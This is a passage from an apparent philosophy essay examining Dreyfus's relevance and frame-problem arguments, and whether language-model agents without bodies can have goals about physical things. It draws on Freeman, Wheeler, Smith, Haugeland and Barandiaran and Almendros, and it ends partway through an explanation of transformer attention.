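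The notice matters only in combination with other facts, which makes an exhaustive search much longer. A system with 1,000 stored facts has 499,500 pairs to consider and more than 166 million groups of three. Faster computers can check more combinations, but speed is only part of the difficulty. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, a search engine can find every page that mentions both "banana" and "mandolin" in a fraction of a second. But somebody has to type both words first. The relevance problem is how a system could work out for itself to look up those two words.

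### Dreyfus's regress of frames

Marvin Minsky proposed organising knowledge by situation. A program would store a description of a typical birthday party, for instance, listing the facts that normally matter at one and what to assume about them unless told otherwise. Minsky called such a description a frame. The only connection between these frames and McCarthy and Hayes's frame problem is that both concern what a program may take for granted.

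Dreyfus objected that a program has to know that it is at a birthday party before it can use the right frame. A set of stored frames is not itself in any situation. To recognise the party, the program must know which features to look for and pick out the cake and the presents from everything else in the room. If another frame supplies this knowledge, the program needs to recognise when to use that one, and so on. In his 1992 book, Dreyfus gave the example of two dots in a picture. To see them as eyes, a program must recognise a face. To recognise the face, it must tell the features from the shadows, which requires a wider context, such as a home, where faces are expected.

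The regress of frames resembles the regress of rules, which starts when somebody has a rule and must apply it. But the regress of frames starts earlier, when the program must find the frame that fits among a great many.

Dreyfus's best-known example is a bet on a horse race. A bettor can usually consider just the horse's age, its past performance, the jockey and the competition. But the horse may be allergic to goldenrod, or the jockey may have just had a fight with the owner, and occasionally such a fact decides the race. Professional bettors can recognize that such a fact matters when they come across it. Crease (2019), in *Why artificial intelligence has brought scientists and philosophers together*, recounts that some AI enthusiasts proposed programming the computer to identify these extra factors whenever they are relevant. Dreyfus answered that the computer would need yet another frame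 to tell when they are relevant.

Dreyfus says only that an experienced bettor recognises the importance of an allergy once she hears of it. He does not say that she would have thought to ask about allergies, and most bettors presumably never do. Even so, her recognition leaves a good deal to explain. She may learn of the allergy on Monday and have to connect it with yellow flowers she sees beside the track on Saturday, though nothing about the flowers suggests a horse.

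The regress is also easier to escape than Dreyfus made it sound. Papert's answer to the charge of circularity, that two unknowns can be settled together, applies here too. A program could test "these are eyes" and "this is a face" as a single hypothesis, without settling either first. The regress also stops wherever a program recognises a situation without using a frame, so it rules out only programs that rely entirely on frames. Dreyfus could accept this, since he thought people recognise situations without frames.

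Wheeler diagnoses the problem more exactly. In symbolic AI, each stored item means the same thing in every context, so something else has to determine when it applies. If that is another item of the same kind, it needs a further item to determine when it applies, and so on. On this reading, the regress comes from starting with context-free items and trying to add the context afterwards.

According to Dreyfus, programmers in the 1960s and early 1970s avoided this problem by working in micro-worlds, artificial settings where the possibly relevant features are fixed in advance. They expected to extend their methods to the everyday world later, but he reports that they never succeeded. It can be hard to notice that a test relies on a micro-world. Oka (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems*, asked language models which of ten listed events, such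 as a broken-down car and mimosa in bloom, should affect a walk to the library. Several models scored consistently well, but the question had already limited the possibly relevant events to ten.

### The warm classroom and the change of context

Dreyfus responded by denying that people face the problem at all. He described a teacher in a familiar classroom who ignores the chalk dust in the corners and the marks on the desks but attends to the marks on the blackboard. If the room gets too warm, she feels drawn to open the windows. She takes for granted that what she writes on the board won't affect them, even if she writes "open windows".

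On the symbolic view, she must have stored these facts and selected the right ones. Dreyfus thought instead that her past experience had changed how the room looks to her, through the loop that Merleau-Ponty called the intentional arc. She responds to a change in the room only if changes of that sort have mattered before. When one does matter, she treats everything else as unchanged, except for the few things her familiarity with classrooms leads her to check. She never considers the chalk dust, so she doesn't have to dismiss it as irrelevant.

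That covers relevance within a context, but a change of context is harder, as Dreyfus acknowledged. The teacher may smell smoke, or remember mid-sentence that she has left her own child waiting at a station, and her skill at running a lesson doesn't enable her to recognize that the lesson no longer matters. Wheeler calls these two difficulties the intra-context and inter-context frame problems. He thinks the problem is most serious in its inter-context form, where nobody can say how many contexts there might be.

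Dreyfus again borrowed from Merleau-Ponty here. Someone who looks at the front of a house already feels some pull to walk round and see the back. Dreyfus suggested that other situations exert a similar pull from the edge of awareness if they have been relevant in the past. The station is faintly present to the teacher during the lesson, so it can draw her attention when the time comes.

The condition about the past is a serious limitation. It accounts well for the teacher who has collected her child from the station every Tuesday, but less well for the bettor, who may never have won or lost money because of an allergy.

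### Brooks's robots and Agre's penguin game

By the late 1980s some researchers at MIT had taken up ideas close to Dreyfus's. Rodney Brooks built mobile robots that kept no internal description of their surroundings, but read their sensors repeatedly and responded to what they detected. Brooks said his robot could handle the frame problem because it used the world as its own model, so it had no description that could go out of date when something moved.

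Dreyfus called this an important advance, and Brooks credited him with having been right about the body. But the robots responded only to a small set of fixed features that their builder had chosen and their sensors could detect, and they did not learn. Dreyfus compared them to ants and concluded that they "finesse rather than solve the frame problem". Brooks's approach removes the need to update a stored description, but it has no obvious way to handle a fact that no sensor can yet detect, such as a power cut announced for next Saturday.

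Brooks and Dennett later joined a project to build a humanoid robot called Cog, which was supposed to talk, handle objects and protect itself. Dreyfus reported that the project had achieved none of its goals and that Cog was already in a museum. Dennett told him that the project had made progress on all of them, but more slowly than expected, and blamed a lack of graduate students. Dreyfus thought this reply committed what Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, an early critic of AI, had called the first-step fallacy, the belief that any early success is progress towards the final goal. His brother Stuart compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree had made progress towards reaching the moon.

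Philip Agre and David Chapman drew explicitly on Heidegger in their program Pengi, which played a computer game in which a player and some penguins kick blocks of ice at one another. Pengi represented roles that any block might fill, such as being close enough to kick, rather than keeping track of each block as an individual object with a position and a weight. Dreyfus admitted that Agre had understood the ready-to-hand better than he himself had at the time.

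But Pengi still followed a rule for what to do when a block filled a given role, and it did not learn from playing. The programmers had decided beforehand everything that could matter in the game, so Pengi operated in a micro-world, though one described in Heidegger's terms, and never had to respond to a new kind of relevance.

### How a rabbit learns a smell

Dreyfus thought that Walter Freeman's work on rabbits offered a mechanism for changing relevance that Brooks's and Agre's work lacked. Freeman recorded activity in the olfactory bulb, the part of the brain that first receives signals from the nose. In his model, learning begins with a need. A hungry rabbit sniffs around until it finds something to eat, such as a carrot. Connections between neurons that were active together then grow stronger, by an amount that depends on how well the food satisfied the rabbit's hunger.

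The next time the hungry rabbit smells something similar, its whole olfactory bulb breaks into disorderly activity. Freeman found that every neuron in the bulb takes part, and that the information lies in the pattern across all of them, not in a small group that detects carrots.

The activity then settles, which Dreyfus compared to a ball rolling to the bottom of a bowl from wherever it is released. The pattern it settles into is an attractor, and all the states that lead to that pattern make up its basin of attraction. The bulb has a basin for each class of smells the rabbit has learned, and together the basins form a landscape. A slightly different carrot on a damp day starts the activity at a different point in the same basin, so it settles into the same pattern.

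Once the smell has selected a basin, it plays no further part. Freeman holds that the resulting pattern reflects what the smell means for the rabbit, given its history, and directly prepares the animal to eat the carrot or carry it off. The bulb does not pass on a chemical description for another part of the brain to interpret. If the action goes less well than it should, the activity jumps to a different attractor and the rabbit tries something else.

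The model accounts for the changes Freeman saw in the rabbit's patterns for familiar smells because each newly learned smell adds a basin and slightly shifts all the others. This distinguishes the brain from a symbolic program, but not from an artificial neural network, which also spreads what it has learned over many shared connections.

Dreyfus applied the model to changes of context using Freeman's claim that the landscape collapses and forms again with every sniff. He conjectured that something similar happens in people with each shift of attention, so they never get stuck in one basin, and neighbouring basins can influence them. Freeman did not claim to know in detail how the strengthened connections produce an attractor. To explain how the rabbit gets to the carrot and eats it, Dreyfus had to add a machine learning technique in which a system learns to predict reward and changes course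 when the prediction drops.

### Explanation or redescription

Dennett complained that philosophers who study thinking by describing how it seems are like people who claim to explain a magician's trick of sawing a woman in half by saying that he only makes it appear that he does. When asked how he does that, they reply that it is not their department.

The complaint fits the classroom example taken on its own. "She responds to a change only if such changes have mattered before" is a good description of what the teacher achieves and what R2D1's designers would have wanted, but it doesn't specify what they should build. Wheeler similarly argued that Dreyfus's proposal remained radically incomplete until somebody showed how a machine could work that way.

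Dreyfus answered with Freeman's model, which offers a real explanation of how a rabbit responds to a carrot. The smell starts a physical process, shaped by past successes and failures, that ends in readiness to eat. Nothing in the olfactory bulb searches through stored facts or rejects the irrelevant ones. Neuroscientists would have to settle whether the model is correct for rabbits, but it is the sort of account Dennett was asking for.

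The model explains much less about the racing bet. Dreyfus claimed that once people think of themselves as skilled copers whose experience has tuned their brains in this way, it is no longer a mystery that anything may be relevant to anything else. Yet a bettor who hears for the first time about a horse's allergy has no basin for allergic horses, so she has to combine what she knows about hay fever, breathing and running. Dreyfus said elsewhere that familiarity with how things behave lets people step back and work out what is relevant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that he did not explain how they do this, which was the original question. He also relied on a model of a rabbit's sense of smell to make human judgement less mysterious, which comes close to the first-step fallacy, although he said the model was very far from human intelligence.

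### Wheeler's defence of representations

Dreyfus argued that giving representations any role leads back to the frame problem, because a system with many representations must find the relevant ones. He was criticizing Wheeler's 2005 book. Wheeler replied that only certain representations cause the problem, and he illustrated this with two robots.

Barbara Webb built a robot that models how a female cricket finds a mate. The cricket turns towards whichever ear is vibrating more strongly, and two neurons are tuned so closely to the rhythm of the male's song that other sounds do not trigger the movement. The context is therefore already part of how the mechanism operates, and the cricket does not need to hear all the sounds in a field and decide which is relevant.

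The cricket's mechanism contains no representations, but a robot built by Nicolas Franceschini and colleagues does. It steers towards a light while avoiding obstacles. As it moves, motion detectors modelled on a fly's eye register the edges of nearby objects, and the robot makes a temporary map of the directions to avoid. It combines this map with the direction of the light, picks a heading, moves, and makes a new map. The map is a representation, but it records only which directions to avoid from the robot's current position, not what the objects are or where they stand in the room. The robot needs no process for deciding whether the map is relevant, because it makes each map only for the next movement.

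This is a good answer to Dreyfus's general claim. The robot contains representations and avoids a regress, so representations as such cannot cause the regress. Wheeler's own diagnosis fits the case better, since the map has its context built in.

But both robots do a single job, and Dreyfus's criticism of Brooks applies to them because they respond to features that evolution or an engineer has fixed. Wheeler concedes that no collection of special-purpose mechanisms obviously explains how an agent moves between an open-ended range of contexts. He looks for an explanation in systems where each part continually changes what many other parts do, and he agrees with Dreyfus that Freeman's account of the brain describes such a system. His artificial example is a kind of neural network in which simulated gases spread and alter how the units behave. Researchers had used such networks for simple homing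 and discrimination tasks, and Wheeler says the evidence is far from decisive.

### People overlook things too

The argument so far compares machines with people who respond to whatever is relevant, but real people often miss relevant facts. Novice chess players overlook consequences that follow from what they can see on the board. Dennett's example of stupidity is someone who locks his keys in his car. The computer scientist Drew McDermott used human fallibility to defend AI against the frame problem. This fallibility also fits Herbert Simon's idea of bounded rationality, that people settle for good enough decisions because they lack the time and memory to find the best ones. A machine could likewise consider only a limited number of facts, even though it would sometimes miss a relevant one.

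Fodor replied that this doesn't settle where to put the limit. Suppose the clinic's agent saves effort by reading only e-mails that contain the word "vaccine" or "refrigerator". It will miss the electricity company's message about the power cut, which contains neither. Wheeler adds that if a shortcut applies in the same way everywhere, there is no reason to expect that the facts it leaves out are irrelevant. If the system chooses its shortcuts to suit the situation, it has to recognise the situation first.

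Fodor and Wheeler are right that human error does not explain human success, but the fact that people err still changes what a critic of AI has to show. A machine does not need to be certain that it has considered everything important, since no person meets that standard. The relevance claim then becomes a matter of degree. It concerns how often a system without embodied know-how misses something a competent person would have noticed, and whether it does so more often as situations grow less familiar. A limit on what the system considers also does not have to come from a rule that it consults. Experience can set the limit gradually, as it does when Freeman's rabbit learns to ignore the smell of damp earth.

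### A body much like ours

At the end of the 2007 paper, Dreyfus described what his solution would require. The rabbit's landscape depends on what satisfies a rabbit, and what people find significant depends in the same way on their needs, their size, how they move, and how they understand themselves and their culture. For things to be significant to a program in the way they are to people, the program would therefore need a model of a body very much like a human one, with its desires, pleasures and pains, as well as a working model of the human brain. Dreyfus thought such a program had no chance of ever existing.

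Dreyfus asked for a *model* of a body, so his objection here is practical. A detailed enough simulation would satisfy him, but he did not believe anyone could make one. This fits his earlier view that nothing in principle prevents somebody from building an artificial embodied agent.

The step from human needs to a human-like body is the weakest in the argument. Human needs plausibly determine what is relevant in human affairs. For example, a warm refrigerator of measles vaccine would not matter if nobody could catch measles. But it does not follow that only something with those needs can keep track of what is relevant to people. A vet learns what matters to a rabbit, including which smells will frighten it, although she has no appetite for hay and has never run from a fox. Dreyfus could reply that the vet has been hungry and frightened herself, and draws on this when she treats the rabbit.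 He would then need to show that she could not have learned the same things from watching rabbits and from other people's records of them.

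## The argument that a system without a body has no goals about physical things

Suppose a machine could learn what matters to people in the way a vet learns what matters to rabbits. It would cope well with changes in relevance, and the relevance claim would be false of it. Somebody could still insist that it had no goals about refrigerators, vaccines or anything else physical. People who say this seldom set out their reasoning in steps, but the most plausible version is this:

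1. A goal is about a physical thing only if the thing figures for the system as what it is.
2. Things figure for a system as what they are only against a background of coping.
3. A background of coping requires a body, and needs to which outcomes matter.
4. Language model agents have neither a body nor needs.
5. Therefore, language model agents have no goals about physical things.

The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects its conclusion has to reject a premise. Premise 1 depends on what it means for a thing to figure for a system as what it is. An automatic door opens for a customer, but it would also open for a runaway trolley, so the customer does not figure for the door as a customer. A nurse, by contrast, handles a vial as vaccine, which can spoil and which some child will need.

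Premise 4 concerns a body that the agent itself uses to deal with things, and needs that would make failure bad for it. A text-based agent plausibly has neither, although it has a body in the sense that it runs on physical computers that use electricity. If engineers connected it to a robot arm, it would have something more like the relevant kind of body but still no needs, so the arm alone would not defeat the argument.

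### Which premises come from Dreyfus

Premises 2 and 3 are close to claims Dreyfus made. In his 2007 paper, he held that solicitations open up a world for people, who can then step back from what they are doing and "perceive things as things". He also held that what is significant to someone depends on her needs and her body.

But Dreyfus used these ideas to answer a different question, which was what a program would need "so that it could learn to act intelligently in our world". His answer included a model of a body much like ours, and he predicted that programs without what he listed would fail to act intelligently. He did not ask whether a program that acted intelligently without human needs would have any goals, presumably because he did not expect such a program to exist.

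Premise 1 and the application to language models in premise 4 are additions to Dreyfus's argument, so anyone defending the whole argument needs support from other sources.

### Smith's memory stick

The best support for premise 1 comes from the philosopher of computing Brian Cantwell Smith, in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). *Let's try and understand Brian Cantwell Smith again* (Keer, 2022) quotes an example from the book. A user tells a computer to copy a file to the USB stick in slot A. Just before the computer carries out the command, a trickster swaps the stick for another, and the computer copies the file to that one. A person could easily do the same, but Smith objects that the computer cannot represent the two cases as different. It cannot distinguish "what is in the drive" from the particular stick that fits that description at the time.

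Similarly, suppose a thief replaces the clinic's vaccines with identical vials of salt water, and the agent keeps the refrigerator at 5 °C. A pharmacist supervising from another city would do the same. When she found out, she would say that she had been looking after salt water while the vaccines were getting warm somewhere else. Her goal had been about the original vials all along, not whatever was in the refrigerator.

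If the nurse e-mailed the agent about the theft, the agent might well draft a report of the missing vials and order new ones. The computer in Smith's example cannot do anything like this. So part of what Smith asks for is an ability that experimenters can test.

In Scientific American's *What's Still Lacking in Artificial Intelligence*, Smith illustrates this ability with a cup of coffee. If the cup seemed to leap two inches into the air, he would suspect that he had blinked or that someone had jostled the desk. He would not trust what he saw, because he judges it against a world in which cups do not leap. An agent does something similar if it questions a steady temperature log when the nurse says the boxes feel warm.

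But Smith also thinks the system must care about being right. In *On Brian Cantwell Smith and the Promise of AI*, Melanie Mitchell quotes his remark that the difference between right and wrong "must matter, to it". Smith called this committed kind of thinking "judgment" and what computers do "reckoning", by which he meant manipulating representations without understanding what they are about.

Smith's work also somewhat supports premise 2. He held that the world does not come already divided into objects. Two surveyors may count different numbers of islands in the same group because one of them includes the larger rocks. On Smith's view, how people divide up the world depends partly on their interests, culture and projects, so a system with no interests or projects might have no reason to divide it one way rather than another.

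The memory stick is an awkward example for premise 2, however. The computer is in direct electrical contact with the stick, but that contact does not let it relate to the stick as an object, and it cannot keep track of the stick once the contact breaks. Smith thought that representations make such tracking possible, with the help of a vast network of social practices. Keer reports that Smith considered the movement that stressed the body's role in AI important but insufficient, because it concentrated on how systems interact with their immediate surroundings. Smith therefore offers good reasons to think that having a goal about a thing takes more than responding to it, but much less reason to think that bodily skill makes the difference.

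### Haugeland on giving a damn

Smith took part of his idea of caring from John Haugeland, a philosopher and former student of Dreyfus, who complained that computers "don't give a damn". Haugeland first made the point about language. According to Lancaster University's *The Prospects for AI*, he reasoned that computers have no sense of self that an experience could diminish or enlarge, and that people can understand some of what others say only because they know guilt, shame or embarrassment. Someone who does not see that an incident was embarrassing will have trouble translating an account of it into German.

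Haugeland later extended the point to things. Epoché Magazine's *Heidegger's Bots* (2023) quotes a passage in which he argues that a person's understanding of herself includes an understanding of other things. In his example, someone who understands herself as a teacher has to be able to tell an exam paper from scrap paper and a puzzled pupil from a bored one. If she keeps getting these wrong, she fails as a teacher, so she has a stake in getting them right. On this view, things show up as what they are because somebody's way of life depends on it. That would support premises 2 and 3 together.

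A critic could accept that caring makes people try harder to understand things but deny that it is part of understanding them. *Haugeland's understanding* (2025) sides with Haugeland against such "additive" theories, which roughly treat caring as an addition to an already complete understanding. It argues that nothing can understand at all without caring and the capacity to take responsibility.

The translation example is persuasive because the incident is about embarrassment. It is less clear that understanding "keep the vaccines between 2 and 8 °C" requires the ability to feel shame.

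Haugeland's argument also does not fully explain what makes a goal about a particular thing. The pharmacist's conscience and her job may explain why the outcome matters to her, but not why her goal is about the vials in that refrigerator rather than a similar set in the next town. An address, a stock list and a temperature reading help explain that, and the agent has those too. A defender of the argument needs to show that caring helps determine what a goal is about, as well as whether there is a goal.

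David Chapman, who wrote Pengi with Philip Agre, commented under Keer's post that nobody clearly understands what it could mean to actually care about the world, but he agreed with what he took to be Smith's view, that all AI systems so far lack such caring. They may both be right, but it is hard to test a system for caring when nobody can describe clearly what caring is.

### Barandiaran and Almendros on agency

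Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, are more specific about what language models lack. They draw on theories that treat cognition as embodied, and they use three conditions for agency from earlier work by Barandiaran and colleagues:

- Individuality: the system produces or sustains itself, and so marks itself off from its surroundings.
- Normativity: things can go well or badly for the system by standards that arise from its own activity.
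- Interactional asymmetry: the system is the source of what it does, and adjusts its dealings with its surroundings to meet those standards.

A bacterium swimming towards sugar meets all three conditions. Its metabolism builds its membrane and keeps its own reactions going. Because the bacterium has to maintain itself this way, sugar is good for it and some other chemicals are poison. It also controls its own movement towards the sugar. Barandiaran and Almendros contrast this with a hospital patient in the care of a nurse. The nurse's actions serve the patient's needs, but the patient isn't the one acting.

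They argue that ChatGPT fails the first two conditions. People and machines have to maintain it, and it is hard to say what the individual would be, since the candidates include the text passing through the network, the network itself and the hardware. Nothing it does puts its existence at risk, and its developers choose the measure of error used in training. They also observe that a model can often find a mistake in its earlier output when asked, but does not do so unprompted. This observation applies less to agents, since developers now often build such checking into models that reason in steps.

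Barandiaran and Almendros reach a more qualified conclusion about asymmetry. A language model only responds to prompts, which they compare to rolling down a fixed path. But when software feeds a model's output back to it, as happens in an agent, the output changes what the model will do next. They think this makes the system less reactive.

They conclude that language models are not autonomous agents, and their case is strong if one accepts their conditions for agency. But this conclusion gives less support than one might expect to the claim that a system without a body has no goals about physical things. The bacterium meets every condition, although sugar surely does not figure for it as sugar, so a system can be an agent in their sense and still fail premise 1.

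They also accept that machines can have goals in one sense of the word. They distinguish the end state of a machine's operation from the purpose of a person's action, but use "goal" for both. People can give a language model a goal in ordinary language, and the model can at least partly check its results against that wording. On their view, though, the model has no concern for whether it reaches the goal.

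### Human and animal test cases

Whatever goals require, the requirements have to allow for goals that people and animals obviously have.

An astronomer who wants to photograph a black hole clearly has a goal about the black hole, even though nobody has ever handled one and astronomers know about them only through instruments and mathematics. So premise 2 cannot mean that people must have coped with a thing before they can have goals about it. A defender can weaken the premise to require only that they have coped with some physical things. The astronomer has spent her life coping with cups, doors and telescope controls, and on this view everything she knows about black holes depends on that experience.

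This is reasonable, but it concedes a lot. If theory and instruments can extend someone's goals from cups to black holes, the defender has to explain why temperature readings and other people's descriptions could not give an agent a goal about a refrigerator. His argument works only if the astronomer's early experience with cups contributes something no description could replace.

Someone who has been able to move very little since birth may never have opened a window or hammered a nail. Yet when she says she wants the window open, her goal is about the window, so premise 3 is false if it requires skilled movement. A defender will reply that she can see the window, feels the heat in the room and has needs. Merleau-Ponty would add that looking is a bodily skill. But the premise now depends mostly on her senses and needs, rather than on the walking and hammering that Dreyfus used to illustrate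 know-how. This removes much of the reason to think that his work on skill supports the premise.

Someone can also have a goal without being the source of the movement that achieves it. On Barandiaran and Almendros's account, the hospital patient is not acting while the nurse turns him over in bed, but he may very much want her to do it.

A commander gives all her orders by message and never sees the bridge she wants her troops to hold. The soldiers find the bridge, dig in and notice when the river rises. She relies on them for much of the skill that connects her order to the bridge, just as the clinic's agent relies on a nurse who knows how to handle vials. Barandiaran and Almendros describe a similar idea as part of a view they go on to criticise, that a language model without a robotic body could not pick up an umbrella but could text someone to take one.

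If the commander can rely on other people's skill, the defender must explain why the agent cannot. He can answer that the commander has crossed bridges herself and knows what she is asking of her troops. That probably makes her a better commander, but it does not show that somebody who had only read about bridges could not give an order about this one.

A rabbit has the body, hunger and well-practised skills that the agent lacks, but it has difficulty meeting the requirement in premise 1. In Walter Freeman's model, when the rabbit smells a carrot, the pattern in its olfactory bulb reflects what that class of smell has meant to it, not the particular carrot in front of it. If somebody swapped the carrot for a similar one between two sniffs, nothing in the model would register the swap. By the test Smith applied to the computer, the rabbit has no goal about that particular carrot.

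Smith would probably not have wanted this result. Philosophy Now's *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence by Brian Cantwell Smith* reports his view that all living creatures have some commitment to the world, however simple their thinking. But Mitchell also quotes him as saying that nothing can take an object to be an object until it takes itself to be a knower, and it is hard to believe that rabbits take themselves to be knowers.

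Most people would say that the rabbit is after the carrot. Anyone who agrees has to lower the standard in premise 1, perhaps to responding to a thing in ways that suit the kind of thing it is. The agent doesn't obviously meet that standard less well than the rabbit does, since it orders ice packs for vaccines and would not order them for a box of paperclips. The remaining difference is that the rabbit is hungry, so the argument now depends almost entirely on needs.

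### Coping without a represented goal

Premise 1 also conflicts with Dreyfus's own account of skill. Dreyfus holds that someone absorbed in leaving a room does not experience the door as a door. Combined with premise 1, this implies that people have no goals about the things they handle most skilfully. A defender can avoid this conclusion by restricting premise 1 to explicit goals, but then has to accept that skilful coping is directed at things in some other way.

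Dreyfus compared this other way to following an airport's radio beacon. The beacon gives a pilot no signal while the plane is on course. When the plane strays, the pilot gets a signal that grows stronger the further off course it goes. The beacon guides him even while it is silent, and he can follow it without picturing the runway. Dreyfus thought that a felt tension similarly guides skilled people towards maximal grip, and that it eases as they get closer.

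In the analogy, the pilot reaches the airport because somebody put the beacon there. If a person can reach her goal without representing it, something else must make her tension fall as she gets closer to it. According to Dreyfus, her body and past experience do this.

The learning technique that he added to Freeman's model, to get the rabbit to its carrot, shows how past experience might do this. It is a form of reinforcement learning. In the usual version, one part of the system estimates how much reward to expect from the present situation, and another part selects movements. After each step the system calculates an error:

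*δ* = *r* + *γV*(*s*′) − *V*(*s*)

Here *V*(*s*) is the reward the system expected before the step, *V*(*s*′) is the reward it expects after the step, and *r* is any reward it received during the step. The number *γ*, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

In a simple example, *γ* is 1 and a rabbit expects a reward of 0.6 before a hop and 0.7 after it. It has eaten nothing yet, so the error is 0 + 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.1. The hop went slightly better than expected, so the rabbit becomes more likely to make that movement in that situation. If the carrot then turns out to be wedged under a fence and the expected reward drops to 0.2, the error is 0 + 0.2 − 0.7 = −0.5. Dreyfus suggested that a sudden drop like this prompts the olfactory bulb to switch to another attractor, so the rabbit might drag the carrot away instead of trying to eat it there. He remarked that "there need be no expectation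 of a goal state", and the calculation includes no description of a rabbit that has eaten a carrot.

Dreyfus accepted this even though computers can run the same algorithm. If a rabbit can be directed at a carrot through learned movements and a running check on expected reward, without representing the carrot, a program might be directed at something in the same way. This does not apply directly to language model agents. Developers train language models partly on human ratings of their answers, which serve as a reward. But Barandiaran and Almendros point out that the model's weights stay fixed once training ends, whereas the rabbit in Dreyfus's account keeps checking its expected reward as it approaches the carrot.

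Dreyfus could reply that the rabbit's reward comes from its hunger, while an engineer chooses the program's. Barandiaran and Almendros say much the same about language models. But the rabbit didn't choose its hunger either. A better reply is that a rabbit that keeps failing to find food will die, while a program can score badly forever without suffering anything. This difference may well determine whether failure is bad *for* the system. But a pet rabbit in no danger of starving will still go after a carrot, and it would be odd to say that its goal is less about the carrot than a wild rabbit's.

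### Explicit goals without coping

The clinic's agent is in the opposite position to the rabbit, with an explicit goal (the manager's sentence) but no bodily coping beneath it. Dreyfus holds that explicit goals are derivative, because people represent what they are trying to do only against a background of coping that involves no representation. The goal claim therefore depends on whether the derivative kind of goal can exist without the basic kind.

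In *The Role of the Body in Intelligent Behavior*, a chapter of his 1972 book, Dreyfus asked whether the logical and detached forms of intelligence might be "necessarily derived from and guided by" the more involved forms. He also found it ironic that computers had done best at the supposedly higher functions that people once thought uniquely human, and had made little progress with abilities people share with animals, such as recognising patterns.

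Saying that explicit goals are "derived from" coping is different from saying that they are "guided by" it. If they derive from coping only in the sense that coping came first, we can't conclude anything about machines from that. For example, writing derives from speech, but some people who have never heard speech read fluently.

The claim that coping must *guide* explicit goals is stronger, and it relies on the regress of rules. A sentence such as "stay near me" has no effect until someone applies it to a situation, which people do through know-how. Something in the agent applied the manager's instruction, since the agent ordered an insulated box when the electricity company announced a power cut. Whatever did so came from training, not from having a body. The defender would have to show that this substitute for coping is too limited to guide a goal. That is very close to the relevance claim,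 so the goal claim would no longer be an independent argument.

Explicit goals might also depend on coping for their meaning. A note that reads "vaccines: keep cold" is about vaccines because the people who write and read such notes deal with vaccines. Philosophers call this derived intentionality, in contrast to the original intentionality of people. Barandiaran and Almendros suggest that the derived intentionality of language models is one or two steps further removed from its source. A model's output gets its meaning from the training text, which got its meaning from human writers. When a model writes out its reasoning, that text shapes what it writes next.

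If this is right, a system with no basic goals can have an explicit goal, as long as basic goals exist somewhere else. The agent's goal would be about vaccines in roughly the way the note is, except that the agent also acts on its goal. Nothing Dreyfus wrote about coping rules this out. He argued that explicit thought presupposes a background of coping, and people's coping could supply that background for a machine that uses their words.

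### Three readings of the conclusion

The conclusion that language model agents have no goals about physical things can mean three different things, and the evidence for each is different.

The most sweeping reading is that agents have no goals at all. Daily Philosophy's *The Myth of Thinking Machines* quotes the philosopher Alva Noë, who calls the human animal "a creature of disturbance" and holds that without disturbance there would be no goals, no tasks and no world. If needs are necessary for goals of any kind, premises 3 and 4 lead to this reading. It fits the rabbit, which is hungry, and everyone in the other test cases, since they all have needs. One objection is that treating the agent as trying to keep the vaccines cool is an effective way to predict that it will order ice packs. A defender can call that a convenient fiction, as when people say that a river is trying to reach the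 sea, but it helps us predict far more about the agent than about the river.

On a more modest reading of step 5, the agent has goals, but only about numbers or text. This is perhaps the most natural reading, and it is attractive because the agent only ever receives numbers and text, but it is hard to combine with the premises. A thermometer reading of 5 °C satisfies no need of the agent's, and the agent has no more bodily skill with numbers than with vials. If it cannot encounter vials as vials, it is not clear how it could encounter numbers as numbers. Receiving numbers directly does not help, since Smith's computer was directly connected to the memory stick.

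The third possibility is that the agent has goals about physical things but only a limited understanding of them. People often have such goals. A driver who could not pick out an alternator from a row of engine parts can still want a mechanic to replace hers. Her goal is about the alternator because she uses the word as mechanics do and relies on a mechanic to find the part. This reading fits both derived intentionality and the way Barandiaran and Almendros use the word "goal". If it is right, the goal claim is false, because the agent does have goals about physical things, but an agent without a nurse's experience may still make mistakes about vials that a nurse would not.

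The test cases count most strongly against the demanding form of premise 1, so they favour thin goals over goals about numbers. They do not refute the view that agents have no goals at all. That view now depends on the claim that only things with needs can have goals, and it draws little on Dreyfus's work on skill.

It is also the reading people use most directly to argue that AI is not dangerous. Mitchell quotes the philosopher Margaret Boden: "The robots won't take over because they couldn't care less." In the exchange on Daily Philosophy, Luka Zurkic writes that AI has no intrinsic need to act, and that fear of thinking machines is unfounded because nobody can replicate the human mind. Andreas Matthias replies that soldiers who attack civilians on orders have no intrinsic need to do so either, yet are still dangerous. His comparison shows that a danger need not come from the needs of whoever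 carries out the orders. But soldiers do have needs and goals, so it does not show that something without any goals could be dangerous.

The writers who best support the premises did not find them comforting. Smith was terrified that people would rely on reckoning systems in situations that call for judgment. Barandiaran and Almendros warn that describing language models as mere statistical processors obscures their real capacity and the risk it brings. An agent that poorly understands what ice does to vaccine might tell the nurse to pack the vials directly against it, which would ruin the stock whether or not the agent's goal had been about vaccines.

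## Whether language models' grasp of relevance refutes Dreyfus

The clinic's agent has to connect the power cut to the vaccines, although the electricity company's e-mail does not mention vaccines and the manager's instruction does not mention electricity. If the relevance claim is true, a machine without bodily know-how should often miss such connections. Current language models make many of them, without anyone having prepared them for each topic. Whether this refutes Dreyfus depends partly on how the models make these connections and partly on how well they do so.

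### How a transformer weighs context

Most current language models are transformers, a kind of neural network that Ashish Vaswani and colleagues introduced in 2017. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token as a long list of numbers. The word "cold" starts with the same list in "nurses caught cold" as in "nurses were cold", apart from information about its position, although it means an illness in the first and a sensation in the second. The network then adjusts the list based on the surrounding words, using a calculation called attention.

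From each token's list, the network calculates three shorter ones: a query, a key and a value. Roughly, the query describes what sort of context bears on the token, the key describes what the token offers as context, and the value is the information it passes on. With all the queries, keys and values stacked into tables *Q*, *K* and *V*, the calculation is:

Attention(*Q*, *K*, *V*) = softmax(*QK*ᵀ / √*d*) *V*

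Each query and key is a list of *d* numbers. The term *QK*ᵀ gives a score for each pair of query and key, which the network computes by multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results. Dividing by the square root of *d* stops longer lists from producing larger scores. Softmax then turns the scores into weights that add up to 1 by raising *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total.

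Suppose that *d* is 4 and the query for "cold" in "nurses caught cold" is (2, 0, 1, 1). The key for "caught" is (1, 3, 1, 1), so their product is 2 + 0 + 1 + 1 = 4, and dividing by √4 gives a scaled score of 2. A language model lets each token draw only on itself and earlier tokens, so "cold" has three to draw on. With invented keys for the other two, the results are:

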